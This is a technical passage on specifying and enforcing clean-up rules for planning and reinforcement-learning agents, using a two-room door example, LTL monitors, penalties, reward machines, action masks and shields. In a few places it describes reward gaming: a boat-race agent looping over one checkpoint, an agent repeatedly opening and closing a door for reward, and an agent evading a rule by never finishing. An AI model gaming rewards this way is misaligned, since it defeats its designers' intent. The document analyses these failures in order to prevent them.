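| Closed at first; nobody touches it. | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Closed at first; the agent opens it. | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Closed at first; the agent opens and closes it. | broken | kept | kept | kept |
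| Closed at first; the agent opens it, a colleague closes it. | broken | kept | kept | kept |
| Closed at first; the agent opens and closes it, a colleague reopens it. | broken | kept | broken | kept |
| Closed at first; a colleague opens it. | broken | kept | broken | kept |
| Open at first; the agent closes and reopens it. | kept | broken | kept | kept |
| Open at first; a colleague closes it, the agent opens it. | kept | broken | kept | broken |

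The finish rule and the response rule give different results on only one trace, where the agent reopens a door that it found open. Across finished runs in general, they also differ only in this kind of case. If an obligation is outstanding at the end of a run, the agent opened the door and nobody has closed it since, so the run also breaks the response rule. Conversely, if a run breaks the response rule, the agent was the last to open the door and it has stayed open, so an obligation is outstanding unless the door was also open in the reference state.

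Vacuous and momentary compliance therefore also pass the finish rule. This is deliberate, because a colleague who reopens the door has taken over responsibility for it. The longer formula corrects the one wrong verdict, and it also lets the agent tell in every state whether "outstanding" is true, because "outstanding" refers only to the present and the past. Whether a run keeps the response rule, by contrast, depends on what happens later.

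### Where the construction falls short

An agent can avoid breaking the finish rule by never declaring itself done. This isn't a problem in planning, where a plan has to end, but a learning agent needs a reason to finish, such as a reward it receives only after declaring itself done.

The formula also covers only doors that the agent leaves open. In state 4 of the longer trace, the agent has closed a door that its colleague wanted open, and nothing is outstanding. A designer who wants the agent to leave doors exactly as it found them can add the mirror image,

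closed ∧ [¬ext S ((first ∨ ext) ∧ open)],

and forbid the agent to finish while either formula is true.

Any outside change cancels an outstanding obligation, because the resulting state becomes the new reference state. This seems right for a door with two positions. If the colleague closes the door, the agent has nothing left to do, and if she then reopens it, she presumably wants it open. The definition is less convincing for objects with more than two positions. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a shelf to the floor, and a colleague pushes it slightly aside to avoid tripping over it. If the designer applies the same definition to the vase's position, the new spot on the floor becomes the reference state, and the agent no longer has to put the vase back on the shelf.

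The agent also has to know when ext is true. It can usually infer this, since any change it did not make must be somebody else's. But it will miss changes that cancel out while it is not looking. If it opens the door and goes to the far end of room B, and a colleague closes and reopens the door in the meantime, the agent finds the door open, as it left it. It then treats its obligation as still outstanding and closes the door against her wishes.

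### When an extra goal is enough

If the agent is the only cause of change, ext is always false and the reference state is always the first state. The formula for "outstanding" then means only that the door is open now and was closed at the start, and the finish rule reduces to the end-state rule. A classical planner is given the initial state, so it can check whether the door was closed before it begins. If the door starts closed, the designer changes the goal from parcelInA to parcelInA ∧ closed. Otherwise the goal stays the same. Weld and Etzioni turned their restore rules into clean-up goals in this way. Any planner that accepts a conjunction of facts as its goal can handle these clean-up goals without temporal logic.

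When other people use the door, the designer cannot fix the goal in advance, because the reference state may change during the run. An extra goal also cannot limit how long the door stays open, because a goal concerns only the final state.

Some tasks have no final state. A robot that carries parcels between the rooms all day never declares itself done, so the finish rule places no limit on it. The designer can forbid an obligation to remain outstanding in more than k consecutive states:

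G ¬(outstanding ∧ Y outstanding ∧ … ∧ Yᵏ outstanding),

where Yᵏ means "k states ago". With k = 5, the robot has time for the six-action plan, in which the obligation is outstanding in states 1 to 5. It can no longer double the delay with each opening. If a colleague closes the door, the count ends, and if the robot reopens a door that it found open, the count never starts.

The robot could still close the door for one state whenever the count reaches five and then reopen it, leaving the door open five-sixths of the time. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the share of time the door is open, and no LTL formula can do that for runs of every length. Even fixed counts are awkward to express in LTL. To let a robot visit a hallway at most three times, Yang and colleagues need a formula that repeats the pattern of entering and leaving three times. Klassen and McIlraith's sum of differences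 from the initial state would reflect how long the door is open, but it is a quantity to minimize, not a rule the agent can keep or break.

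## How strict the rule should be

A stricter rule makes the agent's task take longer and, past a certain point, makes it impossible. In the two-room example, a designer can compare the number of extra actions each rule requires with how long the door stays open.

### What each rule costs

Without a rule, the agent fetches the parcel in five actions. It needs a sixth to close the door, but it can choose when to do so. If the agent can close the door while holding the parcel, it can do so before putting the parcel down: open, move, pick, move, close, drop. The door is then closed four steps after the agent opened it. For a single parcel, a deadline of four steps therefore requires no more actions than the end-state rule.

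A deadline of 3 excludes this plan, because two moves and a pick do not fit between opening and closing the door. The agent has to close the door after entering B and open it again to return: open, move, close, pick, open, move, close, drop. This eight-action plan also meets a deadline of 2. No plan meets a deadline of 1 or satisfies the ban.

The differences grow when the work repeats. Suppose B holds ten parcels and the agent can carry only one at a time. Under any rule, it has to cross 20 times, pick up a parcel 10 times and put one down 10 times, which makes 40 actions. The only other actions are opening and closing the door. With no rule, the agent opens the door once, for a total of 41 actions. Under the end-state rule, it also closes the door once, for a total of 42.

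Under a deadline of k steps, the agent can fit k − 1 other actions between opening the door and closing it. It has to pick up or put down a parcel between any two crossings, so c crossings take 2c − 1 actions. One opening therefore serves at most k/2 crossings, rounded down. For n parcels and a deadline of at least 2, the shortest plan has

4n + 2⌈2n / ⌊k/2⌋⌉

actions, where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. With ten parcels, a deadline of 4 allows one round trip per opening and gives 60 actions. A deadline of 2 or 3 allows one crossing per opening and gives 80.

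| Rule | Actions, one parcel | Actions, ten parcels | Longest opening, ten parcels | Total steps open, ten parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 41 | no end | no end |
| Closed at the end | 6 | 42 | 40 steps | 40 |
| Closed within 4 steps | 6 | 60 | 4 steps | 40 |
| Closed within 2 or 3 steps | 8 | 80 | 2 steps | 40 |
| Closed within 1 step, or a ban | no plan | no plan | – | – |

The times assume that the agent closes the door straight after a crossing. The total in the last column is the same for every rule that the agent can keep, because the door stands open for one extra step whether or not the agent closes it between two crossings. The extra step comes while the agent handles a parcel if it left the door open, or between reopening the door and going through if it closed it.

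Tightening the rule from "closed at the end" to "closed within 2 steps" nearly doubles the number of actions, from 42 to 80. It cuts the longest opening from 40 steps to 2, but the door is open for just as long overall. The extra actions may be worthwhile if the worry is that a dog will get out, and the dog needs a few moments to notice an open door. They don't reduce heat loss if heat escapes at a steady rate. By the formula, a looser deadline of 20 steps adds only two actions to the original 42.

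### A price instead of a rule

The rules in the table are hard, meaning that any plan that breaks one is invalid. The designer can instead add a penalty of w actions to any plan that leaves the door open at the end. Fetching one parcel and leaving the door open then counts as 5 + w actions, while fetching it and closing the door counts as 6. The agent closes the door only if w is greater than 1, the number of actions needed to close it. If closing the door took five actions, perhaps because the agent had to go back for a key, a penalty of 3 would no longer be enough.

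A penalty and a hard rule also differ when the agent cannot close the door. Suppose the latch jams as soon as the agent opens it. Under the hard rule, the agent has no valid plan and leaves the parcel where it is. With a penalty w, it fetches the parcel and incurs w. If the designer also assigns the parcel a value v, the agent declines the job whenever 5 + w exceeds v. Weld and Etzioni's strict order of priorities did not allow this trade-off.

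Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, argue for penalizing changes rather than requiring the agent to undo them. In a large task, nobody can tell in advance which facts the agent could restore and which it has to leave changed. If the goal includes restoring all of them, the task may have no solution. With penalties alone, the agent can always find a plan if the original task had one.

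The drawback is that an agent can accept the penalty and leave the door open. A designer who considers an open door unacceptable has to set w above anything the agent could gain by leaving it open. For a complicated task, she may not know how much that is, whereas she could impose a hard rule without estimating it.

### Paying for time

The penalty w, like the end-state rule, ignores how long the door stands open during the job. The sum of differences that Klassen and McIlraith proposed for the shopper's front door does count that time. For a plan that passes through the states s₁ to sₖ after the initial state s₀, the sum is

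d(s₁, s₀) + d(s₂, s₀) + … + d(sₖ, s₀),

where d is whatever measure of distance between states the designer chooses. If d is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, the sum is the number of steps for which the door stands open during the plan.

Suppose the agent has to take m actions in room B. If it leaves the door open until it is back in A, the door is open for m + 3 steps. If it closes the door after each crossing, the door is open for 4 steps, two per crossing. The two plans tie when m = 1, as in the table, and closing the door between crossings is better when m is larger. On a shopping trip m is large, so the agent should lock up when it leaves.

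This comparison ignores the two extra actions for closing and reopening the door. If the designer counts those actions and adds a penalty of p for each step with the door open, closing it between crossings is worthwhile when p(m − 1) is greater than 2. When p = 1, this requires at least four actions in B.

The sum also has a gap, because it stops when the plan ends. If the agent's only goal is to be in B, it can open the door, go through and stop, with a sum of 2. Closing the door afterwards also gives a sum of 2, so the agent has no reason to close it, even though the door would otherwise stay open indefinitely. Klassen and McIlraith mention that the sum could also be used to break ties between plans whose final states are equally good. That would close the gap, because the agent would first have to leave as few changes as possible at the end, and only then minimize how long changes last.

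No plan for fetching the parcel can bring the sum down to zero, because the door has to be open at some point. Klassen and McIlraith call such a change a necessary within-plan side effect. They point out that it is a special case of a landmark, a fact that holds at some moment in every plan that solves the task. Banning a landmark makes the task impossible. Many planners already compute landmarks to guide their search, so a designer can check for this problem before imposing a ban. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that if the designer finds the landmark truly dangerous, perhaps the agent should not pursue the task at all.

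### Charging late or charging early

The method of Klassen and colleagues gives ordinary actions zero cost, so the planner will add any number of extra actions to restore a single fact. Pozanco and colleagues instead use a single total, which is the sum of the action costs plus ω (omega) for every fluent whose value differs between the first state and the last. With one fluent for the door, ω has the same role as w, and the agent closes the door if ω is greater than 1.

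When each changed fluent carries a penalty, the total depends on how the designer has described the world. In one of Pozanco and colleagues' examples, a truck that ends up at A instead of its starting point C changes two fluents, because "the truck is at C" has become false and "the truck is at A" has become true. Likewise, if a designer describes the door with two fluents, "open" and "closed", leaving it open counts as two changes. This unintentionally doubles the penalty, so the agent will close the door for any ω above one half. Pozanco and colleagues treat all fluents alike and would like to let users weight them in future versions.

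Pozanco and colleagues tested two ways of adding the penalty to an ordinary planner's problem. The lazy version waits until the plan has reached the goal and then checks each fluent, much as Klassen and colleagues do. The eager version adds the penalty to the actions themselves, so an action costs ω extra for each fluent that it sets to something other than its initial value. This changes only the action costs, so the planner's problem stays the same size. But the eager version never removes a penalty, and Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that it overcounts changes that the agent later reverses.

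Under eager charging, "open" has a cost of 1 + ω and "close" has a cost of 1. Once the agent has opened the door, closing it adds an action without reducing the penalty, so the agent leaves it open however high ω is. Eager charging discourages the agent from opening the door, but only lazy charging gives it a reason to close the door afterwards.

Lazy charging is also slower than eager charging. On 1,847 standard planning problems, with half an hour for each, the planner found an optimal plan for 948 when it ignored side effects. With ω at 1, it solved 893 under eager charging and 123 under lazy charging. On problems that every version could solve, lazy charging could take from 10 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary planning.

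Lazy charging often made no difference to the result either. With ω set to 1,000, which weighted changes far more heavily than actions, it found a plan with fewer changes than the ordinary one in 37% of the problems it solved. In the others, the lowest-cost plan already made as few changes as possible. The benefit can still be large when a task allows plans with fewer changes. In a satellite-control problem, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 fluents, while a plan with a cost of 12 changed only 3.

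For a single door that nobody else uses, the designer can skip both kinds of charge and add "closed" to the goal.

### Restoring facts and leaving others free to act

Another weakness of counting changed fluents is that the count doesn't reflect whether a change bothers anyone. Klassen and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of plan. A fluent-preserving plan leaves as few unrequested changes as possible. A goal-preserving plan blocks as few as possible of the goals that other agents could previously reach. A policy-preserving plan also protects how those agents meant to reach their goals, represented as policies that specify which action to take in each state they cover.

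The planner checks goals and policies as it does fluents, once the plan has reached its own goal, and adds a penalty for each failed check. To check a policy, it works backwards through the other agent's plan to find what must be true for the last action to succeed, for the last two to succeed, and so on. The policy passes if any of these conditions holds. Checking goals takes the most work. The planner saves a copy of the final state, looks for actions by which another agent could reach its goal from there, and restores the copy before trying the next goal.

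The designer can give each goal or policy a weight. If the weight is the probability that a particular agent will pursue that goal next, the best plan is the one most likely to leave the next agent able to achieve its goal.

None of this necessarily makes the agent close a door. Suppose a colleague in A wants to get into B and can open the door herself. If the door is already open, she can still reach her goal, and her policy skips the opening step. A planner that protects only this goal or this policy will leave the door open. In the 2021 report, Klassen and McIlraith tested fixed sequences of actions instead of policies. The open door counts as a side effect under that test, because the colleague's sequence begins with "open", which is impossible when the door is already open. A designer who wants the door shut for warmth has to protect the fact that it is shut.

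In other situations, protecting facts does not protect other agents' goals. Klassen and colleagues invented a grid world in which a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, and neither can enter an oily cell. The truck can clean at most three cells. The fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17 but left all three of the animals' goals blocked, because every oily cell counted equally, whether or not it was in an animal's way. The goal-preserving plan left only one goal blocked.

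The team also adapted three domains from planning competitions. In storage, hoists move crates into depots, and in zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint patterns on a floor and cannot stand on a painted tile (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*). The table lists the four problems in which at least one plan blocked another agent's goal.

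| Problem | Changed fluents, ordinary plan | Changed fluents, fluent-preserving | Blocked goals, ordinary plan | Blocked goals, fluent-preserving | Blocked goals, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| floortile-a | 6 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| floortile-c | 5 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| storage-c | 14 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

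In floortile-a, the fluent-preserving plan changed only 2 fluents, compared with 6 for the ordinary plan, but it blocked another robot's goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. This is possibly because the painter returned to its starting tile, which restored the facts about its position but may have left it blocking the only path not covered in fresh paint.

In the other two problems, by contrast, restoration freed every goal that the ordinary plan had blocked. Across the ten distinct problems, fluent-preserving plans reduced the number of changed fluents in eight. They blocked fewer goals than the ordinary plans in two problems, more in one and the same number in seven. They blocked fewer of the other agents' policies in four problems and more in none. Ten small problems, each with at most eight listed goals or policies, are too few to estimate how often restoring facts does harm,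 but they show that leaving fewer changes behind doesn't guarantee leaving others better off.

Ordinary planning took half a second or less. All three methods of avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long, including the time to translate the problem, and one goal-preserving plan took nearly 100 seconds.

Klassen and colleagues mention in their ethical statement that protecting goals has its own risk. A robot may disturb the world more to protect the goals on its list, and block goals that nobody thought to list. An agent that only has to close a door has no such reason to rearrange anything else.

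### When the next task is already on its way

Klassen and colleagues call their treatment somewhat myopic, because it considers only what somebody might want to do immediately after the plan. If parcels keep arriving, the right amount of tidying depends on the tasks to come. Under the "closed at the end" rule in the table of deadlines, the agent takes 42 actions when ten parcels form one task. It takes 60 when each parcel is a separate task, because it has to close the door ten times and open it again for each new parcel.

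*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) lets the robot weigh such costs for itself. For each task, the robot generates several plans that leave objects in different places and conditions. It then picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and the expected cost of each robot's next task in the state the plan leaves. A separate neural network for each robot estimates the future costs.

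Their main example is a restaurant kitchen where only the cleaner can wash dishes. A cleaner told to clear the table can quickly put a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, but the cook or server may later have to interrupt the cleaner to get a clean one. Under their method, a cleaner working alone leaves the bowl on the counter, but a cleaner sharing the kitchen with a cook washes it and puts it in the cabinet. A duty to restore the initial state would not have required this, because the bowl was already dirty when the task began.

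In simulated restaurants with three robots and sequences of 30 tasks, the method cut total cost by 20.5% compared with planning each task in isolation, and by 6.7% compared with a version in which each robot considered only its own future tasks. In simulated homes with two equally capable robots, the reductions were 10.4% and 4.5%.

The advantage of considering everyone depended on how much trouble a mess causes others. In a shorter run of 15 tasks, Talukder and colleagues varied the time added for asking another robot for help. When asking added no time, robots that considered everyone did no better than those that considered only themselves, averaging 246 and 244 seconds per task. When each request added 300 seconds, robots that considered everyone averaged 352 seconds, compared with 399 for the others.

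Because these robots know how likely each task is for every robot in the building, and only one of them acts at a time, a designer could let the agent decide whether to close the door. An agent that expects another parcel soon would keep it open, and one that expects the lost heat to burden a colleague would close it. But a good decision depends on an accurate forecast, and an agent that wrongly expects another parcel leaves the door open all night. An end-state rule takes more actions but requires no forecast.

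## Making planners and learning agents keep the rule

A formula divides finished traces into those that keep the rule and those that break it. But an agent halfway through a job must choose its next action based on whether it still has a side effect to undo, such as a door it left open. A monitor provides this information. It is a small automaton that reads the trace one state at a time and stores only enough to determine whether an obligation is outstanding.

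### From formula to monitor

The response rule, G(iOpen → F closed), needs an automaton with two states, "clear" and "pending". It starts in clear, switches to pending when the agent opens the door, returns to clear when the door is closed, and otherwise stays in its current state. A finished trace keeps the rule exactly when the automaton ends in clear.

The finish rule needs a different memory. In the earlier trace where the agent and a colleague take turns, the door is closed and nothing is outstanding in both state 2 and state 4. The agent incurs an obligation if it opens the door after state 2, but not after state 4, because the colleague had left the door open. The monitor therefore has to store the reference state itself. It copies the door's current state at the start and after every outside change, and otherwise keeps the stored value. An obligation is outstanding when the door is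 open and the stored value is "closed".

This update follows from the formula for "outstanding". The formula p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true one state ago. Applying this rule to the part in square brackets gives exactly the stored value, so the agent can discard the rest of the trace. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues use the same property for all formulas with only past operators. Future operators can take far more computation, because the size of the automaton for an LTLf formula may be doubly exponential in the formula's length, as De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues note in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018).

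Without a monitor, the two-room example has 12 states: two positions for the agent, two for the door and three for the parcel (in A, in B or in hand). Combining each with the two possible reference states gives a product of at most 24 states. If the door starts closed and nobody else uses it, the reference state never changes and the agent encounters only 12 of the 24.

Each extra door between the rooms doubles both the number of combinations of door positions and the number of reference states, so n doors give at most 6 × 4ⁿ states. Ten doors give at most about 6.3 million states, compared with 6,144 without the monitors.

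Limiting how long an obligation can stay outstanding to k consecutive states also requires a counter. The case "door open, reference closed" then splits into k cases, one for each counter value. A single door gives at most 6(k + 3) states, or 48 when k = 5, not counting a state for a rule already broken. Ten doors, each with k = 5, give up to 6.4 billion states.

A program does not have to list all these states. If it describes states by fluents, it needs one more fluent per door to record the reference state and a few more for each counter, and it can build states as it reaches them.

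### Rewriting the rule during planning

A planner can check the rule as it searches, without building the automaton in advance. In the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed a planner that starts from the initial state, tries actions, and after each one rewrites the rule as a formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy. This method is called formula progression.

| Formula | What remains of it after state s |
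|---|---|
| a fluent p | true if p holds in s, otherwise false |
| F φ | (what remains of φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | (what remains of φ) ∧ G φ |

The planner applies "not", "and" and "if … then" piece by piece, then simplifies. The next table tracks the response rule, R, through the six-action plan for the parcel.

| State | Action just taken | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | R |
| 1 | open | F closed ∧ R |
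| 2 to 5 | move, pick, move, drop | F closed ∧ R |
| 6 | close | R |

In state 1, iOpen is true and the door is open, so the planner must carry F closed forward. In state 6, the door is closed, F closed becomes true, and only R remains. When a plan ends, no states are left, so a remaining G formula counts as true and a remaining F formula as false. The six-action plan passes. The five-action plan ends in state 5 with F closed still in the formula, so the planner rejects it and keeps searching. The two formulas in the last column correspond to the automaton's two states, clear and pending.

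Progression saves the most work on safety properties. Under the ban, closed → G closed, the formula becomes false as soon as the agent opens the door, so the planner can abandon every plan that begins this way. With a deadline, the time limit in the formula shrinks by one at each state. If the door has to be closed within 4 steps but stays open, F≤3 closed remains after state 1, F≤2 closed after state 2, and so on, until the formula becomes false in state 5. The response rule never becomes false before the plan ends. If the agent has made closing the door impossible, progression alone doesn't reveal it, and the planner may search many useless continuations.

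### Turning the rule into an ordinary goal

Planning problems are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its third version, PDDL3, added constraints on the whole sequence of states. The constraint sometime-after(φ, ψ) requires that whenever φ holds, ψ holds in the same state or a later one, so the response rule can be written as sometime-after(iOpen, closed). The constraint "at end" applies only to the final state, so it has the same effect as an ordinary goal.

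Many fast planners do not support such constraints, but a compiler can translate the problem into an equivalent one without them. For the response rule, the compiler adds a fluent called "hold", which is true at the start. The action "open" makes "hold" false, "close" makes it true, and the goal changes from parcelInA to parcelInA ∧ hold. The fluent records the current state of the two-state automaton, and any classical planner can now find the six-action plan.

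For more complicated constraints, the compiler has to work out which actions can affect them. The leading compiler, TCORE, uses regression, which computes the weakest condition that must hold before an action for a given formula to hold after it. TCORE first grounds the problem by writing out every action for every combination of objects. The result can be enormous when there are many objects.

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, avoid grounding during compilation. Their first compiler, LiftedTCORE, applies regression to general actions such as "open door d". Their second, LCC, uses no regression and adds the same conditions and effects to every action. Under LCC, each action updates the monitor for the state the agent is about to leave, so the monitor is always one step behind. A plan that ended right after "open" would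 pass by mistake, because "hold" would still be true. LCC therefore adds a last action, "fin", which checks the final state. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that both compilers preserve the valid plans, apart from the additional "fin" in LCC.

They tested the compilers on 280 problems from seven domains, using the planner LAMA with a limit of half an hour per problem.

| Compiler | Problems solved | Average actions after compilation | Average compilation time |
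|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 8 | 0.003 seconds |
| TCORE | 245 | about 21,000 | 4.5 to 6.0 seconds |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 7 | 0.02 to 0.08 seconds |

An older lifted compiler, LTL-C, solved 158 problems but could not handle two of the domains. The new compilers produced far smaller problems but did not clearly increase the number solved, partly because LAMA grounds whatever it receives. The delay in LCC also tends to slow planning. LAMA was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161 of the 234 problems it solved with both new compilers.

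TCORE did best on another benchmark, which had hundreds of constraints per problem. The lifted compilers attach each constraint to every general action that might affect it, so the actions become unwieldy. A designer who writes one clean-up rule for each door of a large building could run into this problem.

### Why a learning agent has to see the monitor

A reinforcement-learning agent gradually learns a policy from the rewards it collects, rather than computing a plan from a given description of its actions. Standard algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to choosing an action.

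Suppose the agent is in A with the parcel on the floor beside it, and the door is open. If the agent opened the door, it should close it. If a colleague left the door open, the agent can leave it alone. A policy defined on the 12 original states has to assign the same action in both cases, but a policy on the 24 product states can assign different actions.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and their colleagues named their method the restraining bolt, after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The bolt is a separate program with its own sensors. It evaluates LTLf formulas, gives the agent extra reward when the trace satisfies them, and sends the agent the current state of each formula's automaton. The agent never sees the fluents in the formulas. In one example, a robot waiter has to bring every guest exactly one drink and one snack without serving alcohol to minors. The bolt identifies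 the guests and keeps track of whom the robot has served, which the robot can't do itself.

De Giacomo and colleagues present a proof that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states alone. One step assumes that, given this information, the hidden fluents don't affect what happens next. That assumption fails for a robot that can't sense whether the door is open, because "move" works only if it is. When the automaton for the response rule is in the clear state, the door may be closed or a colleague may have opened it, so this robot needs more than the automaton state.

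In a simulated party with two guests and four deliveries, the agent learned to follow the rules after about one minute of simulation. But a bolt only adds rewards, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will keep the rules during or after training.

### Rewards for closing doors

The designer also has to decide when to give the reward. Suppose each action carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it closes the door. Opening and closing the door once then gives a net reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent can repeat this forever, so if delivering the parcel ends the job, the agent has a reason never to deliver it.

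Learning agents do find such loops. In the boat race from Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it reaches a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. The agent can make 1 point every two steps by stepping off a checkpoint and back onto it. Varricchione and colleagues trained an agent on this task in ten runs of 200,000 steps each and scored it by its clockwise moves minus its counter-clockwise moves, with a maximum of 100. Its median score was 0 because it had learned to go back and forth over a single checkpoint.

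The designer can remove the agent's gain from opening and closing the door by subtracting 1 from its reward when an obligation arises and adding 1 back when the obligation is met. Opening and closing the door then yields −0.1 − 1 − 0.1 + 1 = −0.2, the penalty for two actions. The agent still has a reason to close the door, since closing it loses 0.1 and recovers 1. This corresponds to setting w, the earlier penalty for leaving the door open, to 10 actions.

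Most learning algorithms also discount later rewards. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, a 1-point refund five steps after the charge is worth only about 0.95 points, which gives the agent a mild incentive to close the door sooner.

A reward machine is a convenient way to write such a scheme. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that specifies the reward function and that the learning algorithm can inspect. For the door, the machine gives a reward of −1 on the transition into "outstanding" and +1 on the transition out. Because the algorithm can inspect the machine, it can work out what reward the same step would have earned in a different machine state. When the agent walks through a door that a colleague opened, it therefore also learns about walking through a door that it opened itself. In the paper's experiments,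 agents that used this structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

Reward machines can express any regular language, including properties that LTLf cannot. For the garage door with a single button, a two-state machine can record whether the number of presses is even.

The bolt's rewards need similar care. In its basic form, the bolt rewards the agent after every step if the trace so far satisfies the formula. A trace in which nobody has touched the door satisfies the response rule, so the agent would get a reward for each step it stands still. De Giacomo and colleagues provide a fluent called "Done", which lets the designer give the reward only at the end of a run.

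As with the penalty w, the right size for the charge is hard to choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a Lagrangian scheme that adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Automata detect violations of LTL rules and convert them into numerical penalties. In tests that included the driving simulator CARLA, their agents broke the rules less often than those trained with competing methods and performed about as well on the task, but the method does not rule out violations.

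### Blocking actions

To exclude violations, the designer has to restrict what the agent can do. An action mask gives each action a condition and removes the action from the agent's options whenever the condition is false. Varricchione and colleagues write these conditions with past operators. For the finish rule, the condition for declaring the task complete is ¬outstanding.

In the boat race, their mask let the agent move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, with similar conditions for the other directions. With the rewards unchanged, the masked agent learned to sail proper laps. They also repeated the party experiment with four guests, in ten runs of 4,000 episodes each. The agent with a restraining bolt broke the serving rules a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break them and learned to complete the deliveries sooner, probably because it had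 fewer actions to choose from.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that a masked agent never takes a forbidden action, during training or afterwards, and can still learn the best policy among those the mask allows. But the designer has to find the right condition for every action, which may require some foresight. In one of their examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. After opening or closing the inlet valve, the agent has to leave it in that position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, so the level could rise by 6 litres before the agent can close it. The mask therefore allows the agent to open the valve only when the tank contains 93 litres or less.

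A shield derives such conditions automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a safety property and a simplified model of the environment to build a game in which the agent must keep the rule against an adversarial environment. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. The shield either lists the actions that keep the agent inside this region or corrects any choice that would take it outside. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

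A shield likewise makes the agent turn back early enough to meet a deadline. If an obligation may be outstanding in at most 5 consecutive states and the agent is three moves from the door, it needs four actions (three moves and a "close"), so it has to start back by the second of these states.

Given the same information, a mask can express every restriction that a shield can. Computing a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and its guarantee depends on the model of the environment. A mask needs no such model, but the designer has to do the planning ahead by hand.

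### Keeping the door closable

All these methods fail if the agent can make its own obligation impossible to meet. Suppose the agent needs a key to close the door, and room B has a drain. If the agent opens the door and then drops the key down the drain, neither a reward nor a mask on its later actions can make it close the door.

The designer can prevent this by computing which states are still acceptable:

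1. Start with all product states in which nothing is outstanding.
2. Add every state in which the agent has an action that is certain to lead to a state already in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states qualify.

The agent may then take only actions that keep it in the set. The set excludes every state in which the key is gone and an obligation is outstanding, because the agent can't count on a colleague to close the door. The agent therefore may not drop the key while an obligation is outstanding. If it has already lost the key, it may not open a door that it would have to close. Weld and Etzioni's rules could not express this second restriction.

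A classical planner needs no extra work to satisfy the condition if it finishes planning before the agent acts, because a plan that loses the key too early is invalid. A learning agent acts before it knows the consequences, so it needs the restriction from the first step of real-world training.

An ordinary shield for the finish rule does not stop the agent from dropping the key, because an agent that has dropped it can still keep the rule by never finishing. The states without the key are therefore in the winning region, so the shield allows the drop and then prevents the agent from ever finishing. With a deadline, the shield would block the drop, because dropping the key would make a breach certain.

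*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution that needs no deadline. GR(1) is a restricted form of LTL in which the designer lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must provide. Both lists can include conditions that must hold infinitely often. The response rule fits this form because, on an infinite trace, it means that its automaton is in the clear state infinitely often. The shield allows only actions after which the agent can still meet all such conditions, so it would block the drop.

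But Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield does not force the agent to meet them. An agent could keep the key and leave the door open indefinitely. To make it act, it needs a reward for finishing, a penalty for each step, or a deadline. A deadline forces it to close the door once no other action would be safe.

The guarantee also depends on the designer's assumptions. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, and the designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the original shield's behaviour is undefined. Their system then pauses the agent and uses a logic-based learning program to weaken the assumptions to match what happened. If no shield can satisfy the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the system weakens the guarantees too. They report near-optimal rewards and perfect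 compliance in the mine-pump example and an Atari game. For a clean-up rule, such a repair could weaken the duty to close the door, so somebody should review the change.

### When closing can fail

So far, the "close" action has always worked. Suppose the latch catches only 80% of the time, independently on each try. The monitor then has to observe the door itself, because clearing the obligation whenever the agent chose "close" would be wrong after one try in five.

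An agent that keeps trying to close the door will still satisfy the response rule with probability 1, although an endless series of failures remains logically possible. A deadline limits the number of tries, so the probability of meeting it is below 1. The next table compares two plans for fetching the parcel. In the first, the agent closes the door once it is back in A, before it puts the parcel down. In the second, it closes the door after each crossing, so it has to succeed twice.

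| Deadline | Probability of success, closing once | Probability of success, closing after each crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.800 | 0.984 |
| 5 steps | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 6 steps | 0.992 | 0.999 |

The second plan does better because the agent can start trying two steps earlier after each opening. With a deadline of 4, it has three tries for each opening, so its chance of meeting both deadlines is 0.992 × 0.992, or about 0.984. This plan takes eight actions instead of six, even when the latch catches every time.

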